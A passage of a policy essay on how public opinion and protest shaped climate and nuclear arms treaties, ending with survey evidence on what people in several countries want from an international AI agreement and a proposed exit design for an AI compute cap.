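The strikers did not cause all of this. Europe had just had a very hot summer, and Commission officials had been working on a plan for zero net emissions before the strikes grew. But the strikes made climate change a more prominent issue just before an election, and parties could see the effect in the votes. The yellow vests succeeded faster with fewer people. They were resisting a specific cost that one government could withdraw, whereas the strikers wanted many governments to impose costs.

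Many people may sympathise with both movements. In early 2019 the economists Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre asked about 3,000 French people about a carbon tax whose revenue would go back to every adult in equal payments. Most rejected it, and they tended to overestimate how much they would lose. *Emotional reactions to climate change*, a survey of France, Germany, Norway and Britain, found that respondents rated most climate policies and actions near or above the middle of the scale, but rated higher costs for individuals below it. French and German respondents leaned towards punishing countries that violate the Paris Agreement.

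### Which climate agreements people say they would support

Experiments can separate the effect of an agreement's cost on public support from the effects of its other features. Bechtel and Scheve (2012), in *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, used a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. In summer 2012, the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 adults each in France, Germany and Britain, and 2,500 in the United States. Everyone saw four pairs of imaginary climate agreements and chose one from each pair. The agreements differed in their monthly cost to an average household, how countries would share the costs, how many countries would take part, who would monitor them and what would happen to those that missed their targets.

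The cost of a climate agreement affected public support most. Raising it from 0.5% to 1% of national output reduced support by 10 percentage points, according to *A new approach to making climate treaties work* (Jordan 2013), a summary of the published results. Increasing the number of participating countries from 20 to 80 raised support by about 15 points. People also preferred agreements with independent monitoring and penalties for countries that failed to comply. In three of the four countries, changing an agreement's design could turn majority opposition into majority support. In the United States, such changes raised support from 29% to 47%, still short of a majority.

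These results seem to support the senators of 1997, who wanted more countries to take part. Tingley and Tomz asked instead whether people would make their own country's effort depend on what others did, and most would not. In a 2009 survey of the United States and 12 European countries, an average of 79% wanted their own side to do as much as it could even if others did less. In a World Bank poll of 16 countries, most of them developing, 86% favoured action with or without a global agreement.

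Tingley and Tomz also gave 708 Americans recruited online five scenarios in which the rest of the world made a large or small increase in its use of fossil fuels, no change, or a small or large cut. Respondents rated what the United States should do on a scale from -100 (a large increase) to 100 (a large cut). The average answer was 53 if others changed nothing, 64 if they made small cuts and above 70 if they made large ones. The average did not fall when others used more fossil fuels. The sample had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans, but the pattern was similar in both parties.

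The two sets of findings are more compatible than they first appear. Over half of the 708 Americans gave the same answer in every scenario, but the 23% who consistently wanted to match what others did are a large enough group to produce a 15-point difference between a narrow agreement and a broad one. *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* reports an April 2019 survey of 2,000 people each in France, Germany and Britain, which found that a carbon tax was more popular if other countries adopted one too.

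Tingley and Tomz also asked people about a country that had promised to use less fossil fuel and then used much more. When the country had only said it would cut back, 37% of respondents wanted to stop trading with it, compared with 51% when it had signed a treaty promising to. Negotiators who make a target non-binding to get past a legislature, by writing "should" instead of "shall", may therefore give up some public support for enforcing it.

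### Support that people do not see

Tingley and Tomz suggest that even if most people want their countries to act regardless of what others do, governments may hold back because interest groups are blocking action or because leaders are delaying to win concessions abroad. Governments may also hold back because people underestimate each other's support for action. Altiorem's *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* summarises a survey of about 130,000 people in 125 countries. Worldwide, 69% said they would give 1% of their income every month to fight global warming, but people guessed that only 43% of others in their country would.

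People who thought others would give money were more willing to give too. This may mean that a visible march can increase support by showing people how many others share their view, or it may mean that generous people assume others are like them. Saying yes to a pollster also doesn't commit anyone to paying, and the French government met opposition when it tried to collect a much smaller sum through fuel tax.

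Politicians' offices make similar mistakes. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed senior staff in the US Congress and found that the staff underestimated their constituents' support for limits on carbon dioxide. Those who relied more on business and conservative groups for information made larger errors. Ratifiers act on what they believe voters want, so a mistaken belief can narrow a win-set as much as real opposition would. Correcting that belief would not help much, though, if ratifiers also believe, perhaps rightly, that voters care more about other things.

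### Leaving, returning and leaving again

Presidents took the United States into the Paris Agreement twice and out of it twice in under ten years, without a Senate vote on any of these moves. Obama joined in September 2016, and Donald Trump announced the following June that the country would leave. The agreement barred countries from giving notice in the first three years, so the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. Joe Biden signed the papers to rejoin on his first day in office, and the country was back in on 19 February 2021. Trump began a second withdrawal in January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026.

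Trump is also taking the United States out of the 1992 convention, which the Senate did approve, so the decision to avoid the Senate is not solely to blame. According to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), he gave notice on 27 February 2026, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later. The mainstream legal view, which Biniaz shares, is that a president acting alone can leave a treaty if the treaty allows it and the Senate has set no limits, though the Supreme Court has never settled the question.

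Still, the convention lasted 34 years before a president gave notice, while Trump rejected the Paris Agreement within nine months of Obama's joining it. No Republican senator had voted for the agreement, and no new law supported the American target. Obama had relied mainly on regulations, and in February 2016 the Supreme Court suspended the most important of them, the limits on power stations. The comparison is not quite fair, because the convention also requires much less of its members.

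The Senate matters more for rejoining the climate convention than for leaving it. A future president could rejoin the Paris Agreement in 30 days, but only if the United States belongs to the convention, and some lawyers think rejoining the convention would take another two-thirds vote in the Senate. Biniaz argues that the Senate's 1992 approval is still valid, though no president has tested this for a treaty of this kind. She suspects that some officials wanted to leave the convention because Biden had returned to Paris so easily.

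Domestic pressure on the United States to stay in the Paris Agreement has weakened too. In 2017 several large companies bought a newspaper advertisement urging Trump to remain in it. When he withdrew a second time, Biniaz heard much less from business in public.

A stricter treaty would not have solved the problem. Biniaz thinks the EU would have joined an agreement with binding, negotiated targets, but that the United States and China would not. The next president could leave the agreement reached in 2015, but the only practical alternative was one that the United States would never have joined.

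### Climate conferences without the United States

The United States sent no delegation to COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, E&E News reported in *Trump quits pivotal 1992 climate treaty*. Tens of thousands of people marched there. It was the first big march at a COP since 2021, because the three previous hosts had restricted protest. Dozens of governments wanted a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, but the summit's main text did not mention fossil fuels by name.

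A year later, at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, the hosts' proposed "Antalya pact" also lacked clear language on fossil fuels. This time the EU, Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected it in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. They say it threatened to walk out while many developing countries were willing to accept the text despite its flaws.

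The EU behaved like the government in the numerical example that cannot sign anything below a certain minimum. European leaders may have feared criticism at home for accepting another text that did not mention fossil fuels. They also had reasons that did not depend on campaigners, since EU law already requires their industries to cut emissions and they want foreign competitors to do the same. Protesters gathered outside the venue on 20 November, the last scheduled day, but the governments arguing inside had held their positions for years.

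Refusing the pact had little downside for the EU, because the pact was mainly a political statement and the conference adopted many other decisions without it. About 80 countries signed up to a separate goal of meeting 35% of final energy demand with electricity by 2035. They could do this without the consent of governments that disagreed, and any of them can drop the goal just as easily.

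## What did peace and disarmament movements do to arms control talks?

When nuclear arms talks fail, both sides go on building weapons that could kill millions of people within hours, so people who fear a war have good reason to accept an imperfect treaty. Peace movements drew on this fear, while treaty opponents in the US Senate appealed to people who expected the adversary to cheat and so preferred no treaty.

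### The test ban of 1963

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that was more than twice as powerful as its designers expected. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its 23 crew members died that September. Over the next few years scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk and in children's teeth. The chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists, and a new American group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, bought newspaper advertisements opposing the tests.

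The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, who took part in the protests of the 1980s before he studied them, argues that public alarm changed what governments negotiated about. President Dwight Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred his own ideas, such as sharing civilian nuclear technology. Knopf's *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018) says that protest at home and abroad made the administration realise that a halt to testing had to come first.

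Campaigners had less influence on the text of the treaty. They wanted an end to all nuclear tests, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a year would be enough to catch hidden underground explosions. In early 1963 the Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. The treaty they reached that July banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, but left underground tests legal.

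John F. Kennedy then needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the test ban treaty. Early letters to Congress were heavily against it. The White House encouraged a citizens' committee, which included leaders of the test ban campaign, to advertise and to recruit business people, scientists and clergy. By September about 80% of Americans polled were in favour. Kennedy also promised the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed forces, a vigorous programme of underground tests. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) describes Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat known for his distrust of Moscow, as a crucial endorser. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

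The campaigners got rid of the fallout, but the arms race continued. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, with all the later tests underground. The movement also shrank, which Waging Nonviolence (2017), a magazine about protest, attributes partly to public complacency once governments had signed.

### The freeze campaign

Large protests returned after December 1979, when NATO decided to station 108 Pershing II missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe from 1983. NATO presented the missiles as a response to new Soviet ones and offered to negotiate over both. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, the Soviet government said the decision had destroyed the basis for talks, but later softened its position. Ronald Reagan, who became US president in January 1981, had opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors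 had negotiated and wanted to modernise American weapons before starting new talks.

In 1979, American peace groups were asking their own government to stop making nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, told them that if they asked both countries to stop, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you." Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes how widely support for this idea, known as a freeze, spread. Nearly a million people rallied in New York on 12 June 1982, the largest political demonstration in American history up to then. That autumn, about a third of the electorate could vote on a freeze, in ten states and dozens of cities and counties. It won in nine of the states. Polls in 1983 found an average of 72% in favour and 20% against.

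Reagan's staff took the campaign seriously. His communications director, David Gergen, recalled a widespread view that it was "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program." Robert McFarlane, later the national security adviser, ran a group of officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies who toured the country to argue against the campaign. He told Wittner that they feared losing votes in Congress for new weapons, and perhaps the 1984 election. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped start the campaign, but the FBI found no evidence of this.

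The nuclear freeze never became policy. The House of Representatives passed a resolution for it in 1983, but the Republican-controlled Senate defeated a similar one. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 election programme, but Reagan, who opposed it, carried 49 of the 50 states. Most voters supported the freeze, but too few cared enough about it to vote against him.

The freeze movement changed the timetable and the language of arms control. Knopf concludes that it made the administration negotiate with the Soviets earlier than planned and prepare its own proposals faster. In April 1982, weeks after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." He told the people protesting against nuclear war that he was with them. The Foreign Policy Association argues that Reagan weakened the movement by taking up the cause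 of disarmament, and that people stopped paying attention to the freeze itself. A leader can thus satisfy a movement's general wish while refusing its specific demand, which is easier when the demand isn't put to a vote.

### From the zero option to the INF Treaty

Protesters in Western Europe had the more specific aim of stopping the missiles from arriving. About a quarter of a million people marched in Bonn in October 1981. Five weeks later Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all its land-based medium-range missiles. Several officials who backed the idea expected Moscow to refuse and take the blame.

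Reagan proposed the zero option seven months before the New York rally, when the American freeze campaign was still mostly local, so the campaign can hardly have produced the offer. Public pressure more likely reached him through allied governments. Wittner reports in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* that West European leaders were pressing Washington in early 1981 to resume talks on medium-range missiles, and that the administration was sharply divided over it. Those leaders faced demonstrations in their own countries. Wittner argued in a talk at the Wilson Center that public opposition had persuaded Reagan's advisers to support the zero option. A retired American arms negotiator and a former editor of the State Department's historical documents broadly agreed with his case but disputed important points.

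The Soviet government did refuse. In October 1983 hundreds of thousands of people protested in West Germany and more than half a million in The Hague, but West German voters had already elected Helmut Kohl, who supported the missiles, in March. His majority in parliament approved them on 22 November by 286 votes to 226, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks the next day.

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. He and Reagan met in Reykjavik in October 1986 and came close to agreeing to abolish whole classes of nuclear weapons, but Gorbachev insisted on confining Reagan's planned missile defence system to the laboratory. Four months later Gorbachev dropped that condition for medium-range missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and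 the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. The US Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5.

The result confused some of the people who had marched. An American activist wrote in The Nation about speaking to a German Green party conference soon afterwards. The activist had expected the delegates to be delighted, but many were unsure what to think. They had lost the fight over deployment in 1983, and now a conservative American president had agreed to give up the missiles on terms he had proposed himself.

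### Explanations for the treaty

Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, thinks protest influenced both superpowers. In the autumn of 1983 Reagan told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if "things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue" he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev often met Western campaigners, and said in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations and of movements of physicians and scientists. Wittner credits campaigners' advice for several of Gorbachev's decisions, including a halt to Soviet nuclear tests that the United States did not match.

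Knopf finds that protest can put arms control on the agenda, has little effect on the details once serious bargaining starts, and can help again when a treaty needs votes. His evidence extends beyond the 1980s. *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf 1998) combines case studies with a statistical analysis of American willingness to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War, and finds that protest was a significant source of decisions to seek them. This does not explain why the other side agrees.

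Many of Reagan's admirers argue that the Soviets accepted the zero option because NATO went ahead with its missile deployment. Moscow rejected the proposal while demonstrators might still stop the deployment, and accepted it once Pershing IIs were in place, within minutes of Soviet territory. On this view, the protests delayed the treaty by giving Soviet leaders hope of getting what they wanted without making concessions. The argument is plausible for 1981 to 1983, but it explains less about what came next, because Gorbachev's predecessors responded to the missiles by walking out of the talks, and the missiles had been in place for two years before Gorbachev made serious offers.

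Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, offers a further explanation based on the leaders themselves. He argues that agreement between rivals is most likely when a hawk leads the democracy and a dove leads the autocracy. Voters believe a hawk who tells them a deal is safe, since hawks don't usually want deals. An autocrat has no voters to convince, so his side's agreement depends on whether he wants peace. Approval of Reagan's Soviet policy rose when he began to negotiate, whereas approval of Jimmy Carter's had fallen. Gorbachev removed hardliners such as Andrei Gromyko, the veteran foreign minister, without much concern for how it looked. Goldfien found no evidence that Reagan worried Soviet public opinion would block an agreement. Gorbachev later wrote that Reagan's most important attribute was that the American people trusted him.

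Goldfien tested the theory on two cases, the end of the Cold War and the peace between Egypt and Israel. Both ended in agreement, and both paired a democratic hawk with an autocratic dove. They can show how such a pairing works, but not how often it fails or how other pairings would have done. Protest could still have played a role, since the theory is about who could make a deal, while Knopf's work is about why a deal was under discussion.

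The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank that favours strong nuclear forces, objects that disarmament activism is much more likely to affect democracies than dictatorships, so it weakens the democratic side. The Soviet record gives this objection some support. After a few Muscovites founded an independent peace group in 1982, the authorities harassed and detained its members. Yet Western activists did reach Gorbachev by talking to him and his advisers, and he could act on what they told him without needing approval from anyone who had to face an election.

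Government records and memoirs make clear that the White House saw the freeze campaign as a threat and organised against it, and Reagan linked his interest in disarmament to political pressure in a remark to Shultz. This evidence cannot establish what he would have done without the campaign. He had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and Knopf suggests only that the movement may have helped to bring out this dislike. The Soviet evidence is harder to interpret. Gorbachev's tribute to the peace movements appeared in the *Washington Post* while he was courting the Western public. He also wanted to relieve a failing economy and remove the Pershing missiles, and any of these motives would have led him towards the same treaty.

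Writers on the period are seldom neutral either. Peterson (2011) complains in *Peace through strength* that historians of Reagan mostly ignore the threat the freeze campaign posed to him in 1982 and 1983, and that former members dominate the writing about the campaign. *Freeze!*, the Arms Control Association's favourable review of a book by the historian Henry Richard Maar, is by a writer who had already argued that the movement changed policy. If we allow for these loyalties, the evidence that the movement mattered is strongest for the American decision to start talking and weakest for the Soviet decision to accept.

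### Why hawks find treaties easier to sell

Carter signed SALT II, a treaty with Moscow that limited long-range missiles and bombers, in June 1979, but the Senate never voted on it. Kreps and colleagues explain why with a mathematical model, which they check against archives and interviews about four treaties.

In the model, politicians care about what their country can spend on other things and about its strength relative to an adversary. If *m* is the share of national resources that goes to the military, and *f* is the adversary's share, a politician values the situation at

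(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*)

where *g* is larger for hawks. Suppose that *m* is 0.20 and *f* is 0.10, and that a treaty would cut them to 0.16 and 0.05. The table applies the formula to a hawk with a *g* of 0.9 and a dove with a *g* of 0.4.

| | No treaty | Treaty, adversary complies | Treaty, adversary cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1.40 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| Dove | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.09 |

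A hawkish president is worse off under an arms agreement if the adversary cheats, and so will sign only after concluding that the adversary will comply. A dovish president wants to spend less on arms anyway and gains from signing whether or not the adversary complies. A senator who knows less than the president about Soviet intentions can therefore learn about them only when the president who signs is a hawk.

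A dovish president needs someone else to vouch for the treaty, usually a senator who specialises in defence and leans towards the hawks. That senator can demand concessions in return. Other senators may still believe the endorsement, even knowing that the president made concessions to get it, because the specialist would have demanded more to endorse an unsafe treaty. The model predicts that doves can get treaties through the Senate but will have to concede more than hawks would, typically by agreeing to weapons that the treaty doesn't cover.

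| Treaty | President | Main price at home | Result in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon (Republican) | A new submarine and bomber, which he wanted anyway | 88–2 on each of two agreements |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter (Democrat) | Growth in defence spending of about 4%, up from 3% | No vote |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush (Republican) | Almost nothing | Unanimous approval |
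| New START, 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons | 71–26 |

Carter's staff calculated in November 1978 that they had to win 20 of the 24 undecided senators. Jackson, who had helped Kennedy in 1963, compared SALT II to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, wanted to be president and opposed the treaty. That left Sam Nunn, a conservative Democrat whose judgement on defence other senators followed. He asked for real growth of at least 4 to 5% in the defence budget. Carter resisted, in part because three liberal senators had warned him against agreeing to more weapons to get the treaty passed, but he conceded about 4% on 12 December 1979. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan later that month, and Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside.

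Kreps and colleagues think Carter came close, and they cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell's judgement that the treaty would have passed if the Senate had voted in mid to late August. That is hard to know, because five days after Carter's concession, Nunn and 18 other senators wrote to him about America's slipping military position, and 34 votes would have been enough to block ratification. The comparison between presidents is also limited, because relations with Moscow were better in 1972 and 2002 than when the Democrats needed votes, and the model cannot separate hawkish conviction from a wish to deny the other party a success.

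Ordinary voters played little part in this history. Just before the vote on New START, a Pew survey found that most Americans supported the treaty, but 83% had heard little or nothing about it. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, although large majorities favoured it in polls. Every Democratic senator who voted supported it, but only 7% of Republican senators did. When voters pay so little attention to an issue, a handful of specialists can determine what a government must concede to get an agreement approved, whatever the public thinks.

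Survey experiments suggest that voters trust hawks more on this subject. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) found that hawks have an advantage over doves in domestic support when they start a reconciliation with an enemy. Foreign audiences may respond better to doves. In a 2021 experiment, 2,186 Americans read about a future Russian leader who closed one of Russia's seven Arctic bases, in a region where the United States was stronger. About 30% wanted to close American bases in return if the leader was a hawk, and about 46% if he was a dove. Among another 2,389 people, who read that Russia was stronger, support was below 20% for either kind of leader. A reputation that helps a negotiator at home can therefore hurt abroad, and neither reputation helps much when the foreign public believes its own side is weaker.

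### Agreements without the main military powers

Campaigners who cannot win Senate approval for a treaty can try to write one that doesn't need it. In 1992 six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which publicised how mines kill and maim civilians, many of them children, long after wars end. UN talks on landmines worked by consensus, so any large military power could hold up a ban. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban, regardless of which countries stayed away.

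The United States joined the final negotiations on a landmine ban in Oslo in September 1997 and asked for changes, including an exception for the Korean border. The other governments refused, and it withdrew. In December, 122 states signed the treaty, which the United States, Russia and China still have not joined. Because its supporters had stopped trying to include those three countries, they no longer needed terms that those governments could get approved at home, and the campaign could hold out for a ban without exceptions.

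Knopf notes that the campaign against anti-personnel mines relied mainly on moral argument. Campaigners hoped shame would restrain even countries that had not signed the treaty, and for years it seemed to. Trade in the mines almost stopped, and the United States used hardly any after 1991. The restraint weakened when governments felt threatened. The United States agreed to send mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty.

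Supporters of a ban on nuclear weapons followed the same plan with fewer advantages. They first held conferences on what a nuclear explosion would do to people, and in July 2017, 122 governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons at the United Nations. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) counts 95 signatories, none of which has nuclear weapons. According to Knopf, the supporters knew that no nuclear-armed state or formal ally of one would join, and hoped to strengthen the norm against the weapons. He suspects that the conferences may have done more than the treaty to reduce the risk of war, at least in the short run, because they taught diplomats what was at stake.

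The Netherlands cast the only vote against the text. It was also the only NATO member to take part in the UN talks, and it did so because of a public campaign. More than 45,000 Dutch people had signed a petition for a national ban, their parliament had debated it, and legislators had pressed the government to attend. Campaigners had enough support to get their government to the talks, but they could not make it break with its allies.

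How useful such a treaty is depends on who has to change their behaviour. Dozens of armies laid landmines, so a ban among most countries protected many people even without the largest powers. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and a ban without them removes no weapons. Control over the most advanced AI is also concentrated, mostly in the United States and China, so a limit on AI agreed among willing governments would resemble the nuclear ban more than the landmine treaty. It might still shape opinion or govern how the signatories use AI.

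### Leaving, and letting treaties lapse

Presidents have left arms treaties without a Senate vote, just as Trump left the Paris Agreement. George W. Bush pulled out of a 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002, and Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that he would leave the INF Treaty. His administration alleged that the treaty was flawed and that Russia was cheating, The Nation reported. NATO governments agreed about the cheating. Former officers and diplomats defended the treaty as fundamental to arms control, and the campaign group Win Without War asked Congress to refuse to fund missiles that would violate it. Europeans did not protest in the numbers they had in 1983, and the treaty ended in August 2019.

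New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without either country having withdrawn. The two governments had used its only permitted extension in 2021, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year, while Trump said he would rather have a new and better treaty. The expiry left the world's two largest nuclear arsenals with no binding limits. Obama had agreed to spend $85 billion on nuclear modernisation to win the votes to ratify New START, and that programme continues without the treaty.

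Finke uses this record to ask how an agreement to limit AI should end. In a paper presented at a workshop in July 2026, Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. Finke reviewed the exit terms of arms and environmental agreements going back to 1922, including New START and the nuclear ban treaty. None of the agreements sets conditions for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. The exit terms mostly cover a country that wants to leave early. Several require the country to cite "extraordinary events" that have jeopardised its supreme interests, but in practice the country decides for itself whether they have.

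Finke argues that an AI cap also needs a process for relaxing it, because a cap gives up large benefits and governments will want to know when they can raise it. Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new international organisation would draw up the conditions for relaxing the cap. Those conditions would have to address AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on them by the deadline, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

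A government could also leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke based this figure on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the leaders and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when the work began could be free of the cap by the time the data centre was finished. The nuclear ban treaty requires a year's notice and keeps a country bound for longer if it is at war, but its members have no nuclear arsenals that could fall behind a rival's during the wait.

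Finke mostly treats each country as a single actor, but the proposed terms would also change domestic politics. An easy exit makes the agreement less frightening to doubtful senators and so easier to ratify. It also gives campaigners only four months to organise once a president decides to leave. Any five-year agreement would run through at least one American presidential election. Finke expects that AI companies confident of expiry would spend the last years preparing to expand, and that the approaching date would prompt lobbying both for and against renewal. Opponents of renewal would have the easier job, because the cap would lapse unless governments acted to keep it.

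## What do people want from an international AI agreement?

Few Americans followed the arms treaties closely, so a handful of senators could decide what concessions to demand for ratifying them. AI is closer to people's daily lives, and pollsters often ask about it. In repeated surveys, most people say they want governments to regulate it. This finding is of little use to negotiators, because an international agreement also has to settle who joins, who enforces it and what each country gives up, and people are much more divided on those questions.

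### A choice between proposals in seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports the best evidence, a conjoint experiment of the kind Bechtel and Scheve ran on climate treaties. The polling company Dynata surveyed 14,239 adults online in December 2025, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

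Each respondent saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, three pairs each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in whether the rules aimed to protect people's safety or strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and rated both on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

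The researchers combined features at random, so they could measure how often people chose proposals aimed at safety, regardless of what else those proposals contained. People chose safety proposals more often than innovation proposals, by 12 percentage points. Since they chose one proposal from each pair, this implies rates of about 56% and 44%. These figures understate the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. When the aims differed, people chose the safety proposal about 60% of the time.

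People also preferred international rules to national ones, but only slightly. When two proposals differed on this feature, people chose the international one about 53% of the time. Their preference for governments over firms was about as small.

The average matters less for diplomacy than the results for each country. In the table, "unclear" means the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

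| Country | Support for regulating AI (1 to 7) | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | 5.59 | Unclear, leaning to safety | Governments | National |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Governments | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, weakly | Unclear | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | Unclear | International |
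| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Governments | Unclear |

The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, were the only countries surveyed whose people did not prefer international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade and the environment, where people's views tend to follow their country's competitive position. Respondents overall favoured international rules more for military AI than for AI in the workplace or policing. Chinese respondents still strongly preferred national rules for military AI, and Americans again had no clear preference.

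If the public had to ratify an agreement, this split would give the smallest win-sets to China and the United States, the two countries that no serious agreement can leave out. Enthusiasm in Brazil or Germany would not make up for reluctance in China. The American result is less of an obstacle than it may look, because Americans were about as likely to choose a proposal with international rules as one with national rules, and they cared a good deal about safety. On this evidence, an American president who could present a treaty as a safety measure would not lose support just because it was international.

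Chinese respondents most liked proposals for national government rules, whether aimed at safety or innovation. Proposals combining safety, government authority and international rules were also fairly popular in China, as they were in Europe and the United States. Chinese respondents might therefore most favor an agreement under which each government writes and enforces its own safety rules, much as countries choose their own targets under the Paris Agreement. This is an inference, because the experiment did not test such a proposal.

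The experiment cannot show the limits of a win-set. Someone deciding whether to ratify an agreement compares it with having no agreement, but these respondents had to choose between two sets of rules. Their ratings of each proposal are closer to a ratification decision, because they could oppose both. Even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint of the scale. But Chinese respondents rated everything higher than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to habits of answering surveys, so a high Chinese score for an international proposal may be weak evidence of support.

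The samples also have weaknesses. About 39% of respondents failed a check that they were reading the questions, although the preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed. Few people with little schooling took part in India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, so some of their answers carry 16 or 17 times the average weight. Without weighting, the results point the same way, and Chinese respondents' lean towards safety becomes statistically significant.

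### Who should join, and who should lead

*Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, a set of conference slides by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, reports a larger experiment on the design of a global agreement. Between June and August 2024, 45,135 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China chose between pairs of international proposals. The number of participating countries ranged from 40 to 160. The United Nations, the EU, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together would lead the drafting. Enforcement could be global, multilateral, domestic or absent, and each proposal covered either AI risks in general or one topic, such as autonomous weapons or job losses.

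Broad participation had the strongest effect on support. People also wanted some means of enforcement, and across the six countries, they preferred the UN to lead. These preferences resemble those in the climate experiments. They do not contradict the Chinese preference for national rules, because respondents could choose only among international proposals.

When researchers asked people directly what worried them about AI, the most common answers were weapons and job losses, yet proposals to protect personal data won the most support. To explain this, the researchers suggest that people may think rules work better for data than for weapons. If so, making people more afraid of a danger may not increase support for a treaty about it unless they also believe the treaty would work.

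The kind of agreement the public prefers is hard to negotiate because each additional country could reject the text, and neither the United States nor China is likely to accept outside enforcement. Talks between the US and Chinese presidents alone would involve the two countries that matter most, but would lack the breadth and UN leadership that respondents wanted.

### Trust in the other side

Distrust between rival countries may help explain why people want the UN in charge. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China on whom people trust to govern AI. In both countries, respondents trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with the EU, technology firms and research institutes in between. People who thought AI was good for society and favoured international cooperation trusted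 almost all of these bodies more, including the rival government.

People in other countries don't have much confidence in the United States or China to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a survey of 25 countries, found that more people trusted their own country and the EU to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China. Many people in other countries would therefore be wary of a rule that Washington and Beijing wrote together, though their governments might still welcome it.

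Americans often hold competitive and cooperative views at the same time. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 through a panel run by RAND, an American research organisation. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher. The share was 72% for the importance of American leadership in AI, and also 72% for how concerned they would be if China led.

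Respondents then chose whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems. The most popular answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who named someone chose either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. Sargent and colleagues read this as openness to international oversight. The evidence is fairly weak, because a partnership between government and business can be entirely American, and because operating an AI system is different from enforcing a treaty. They also treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some of the people who chose it may have distrusted everyone on the list.

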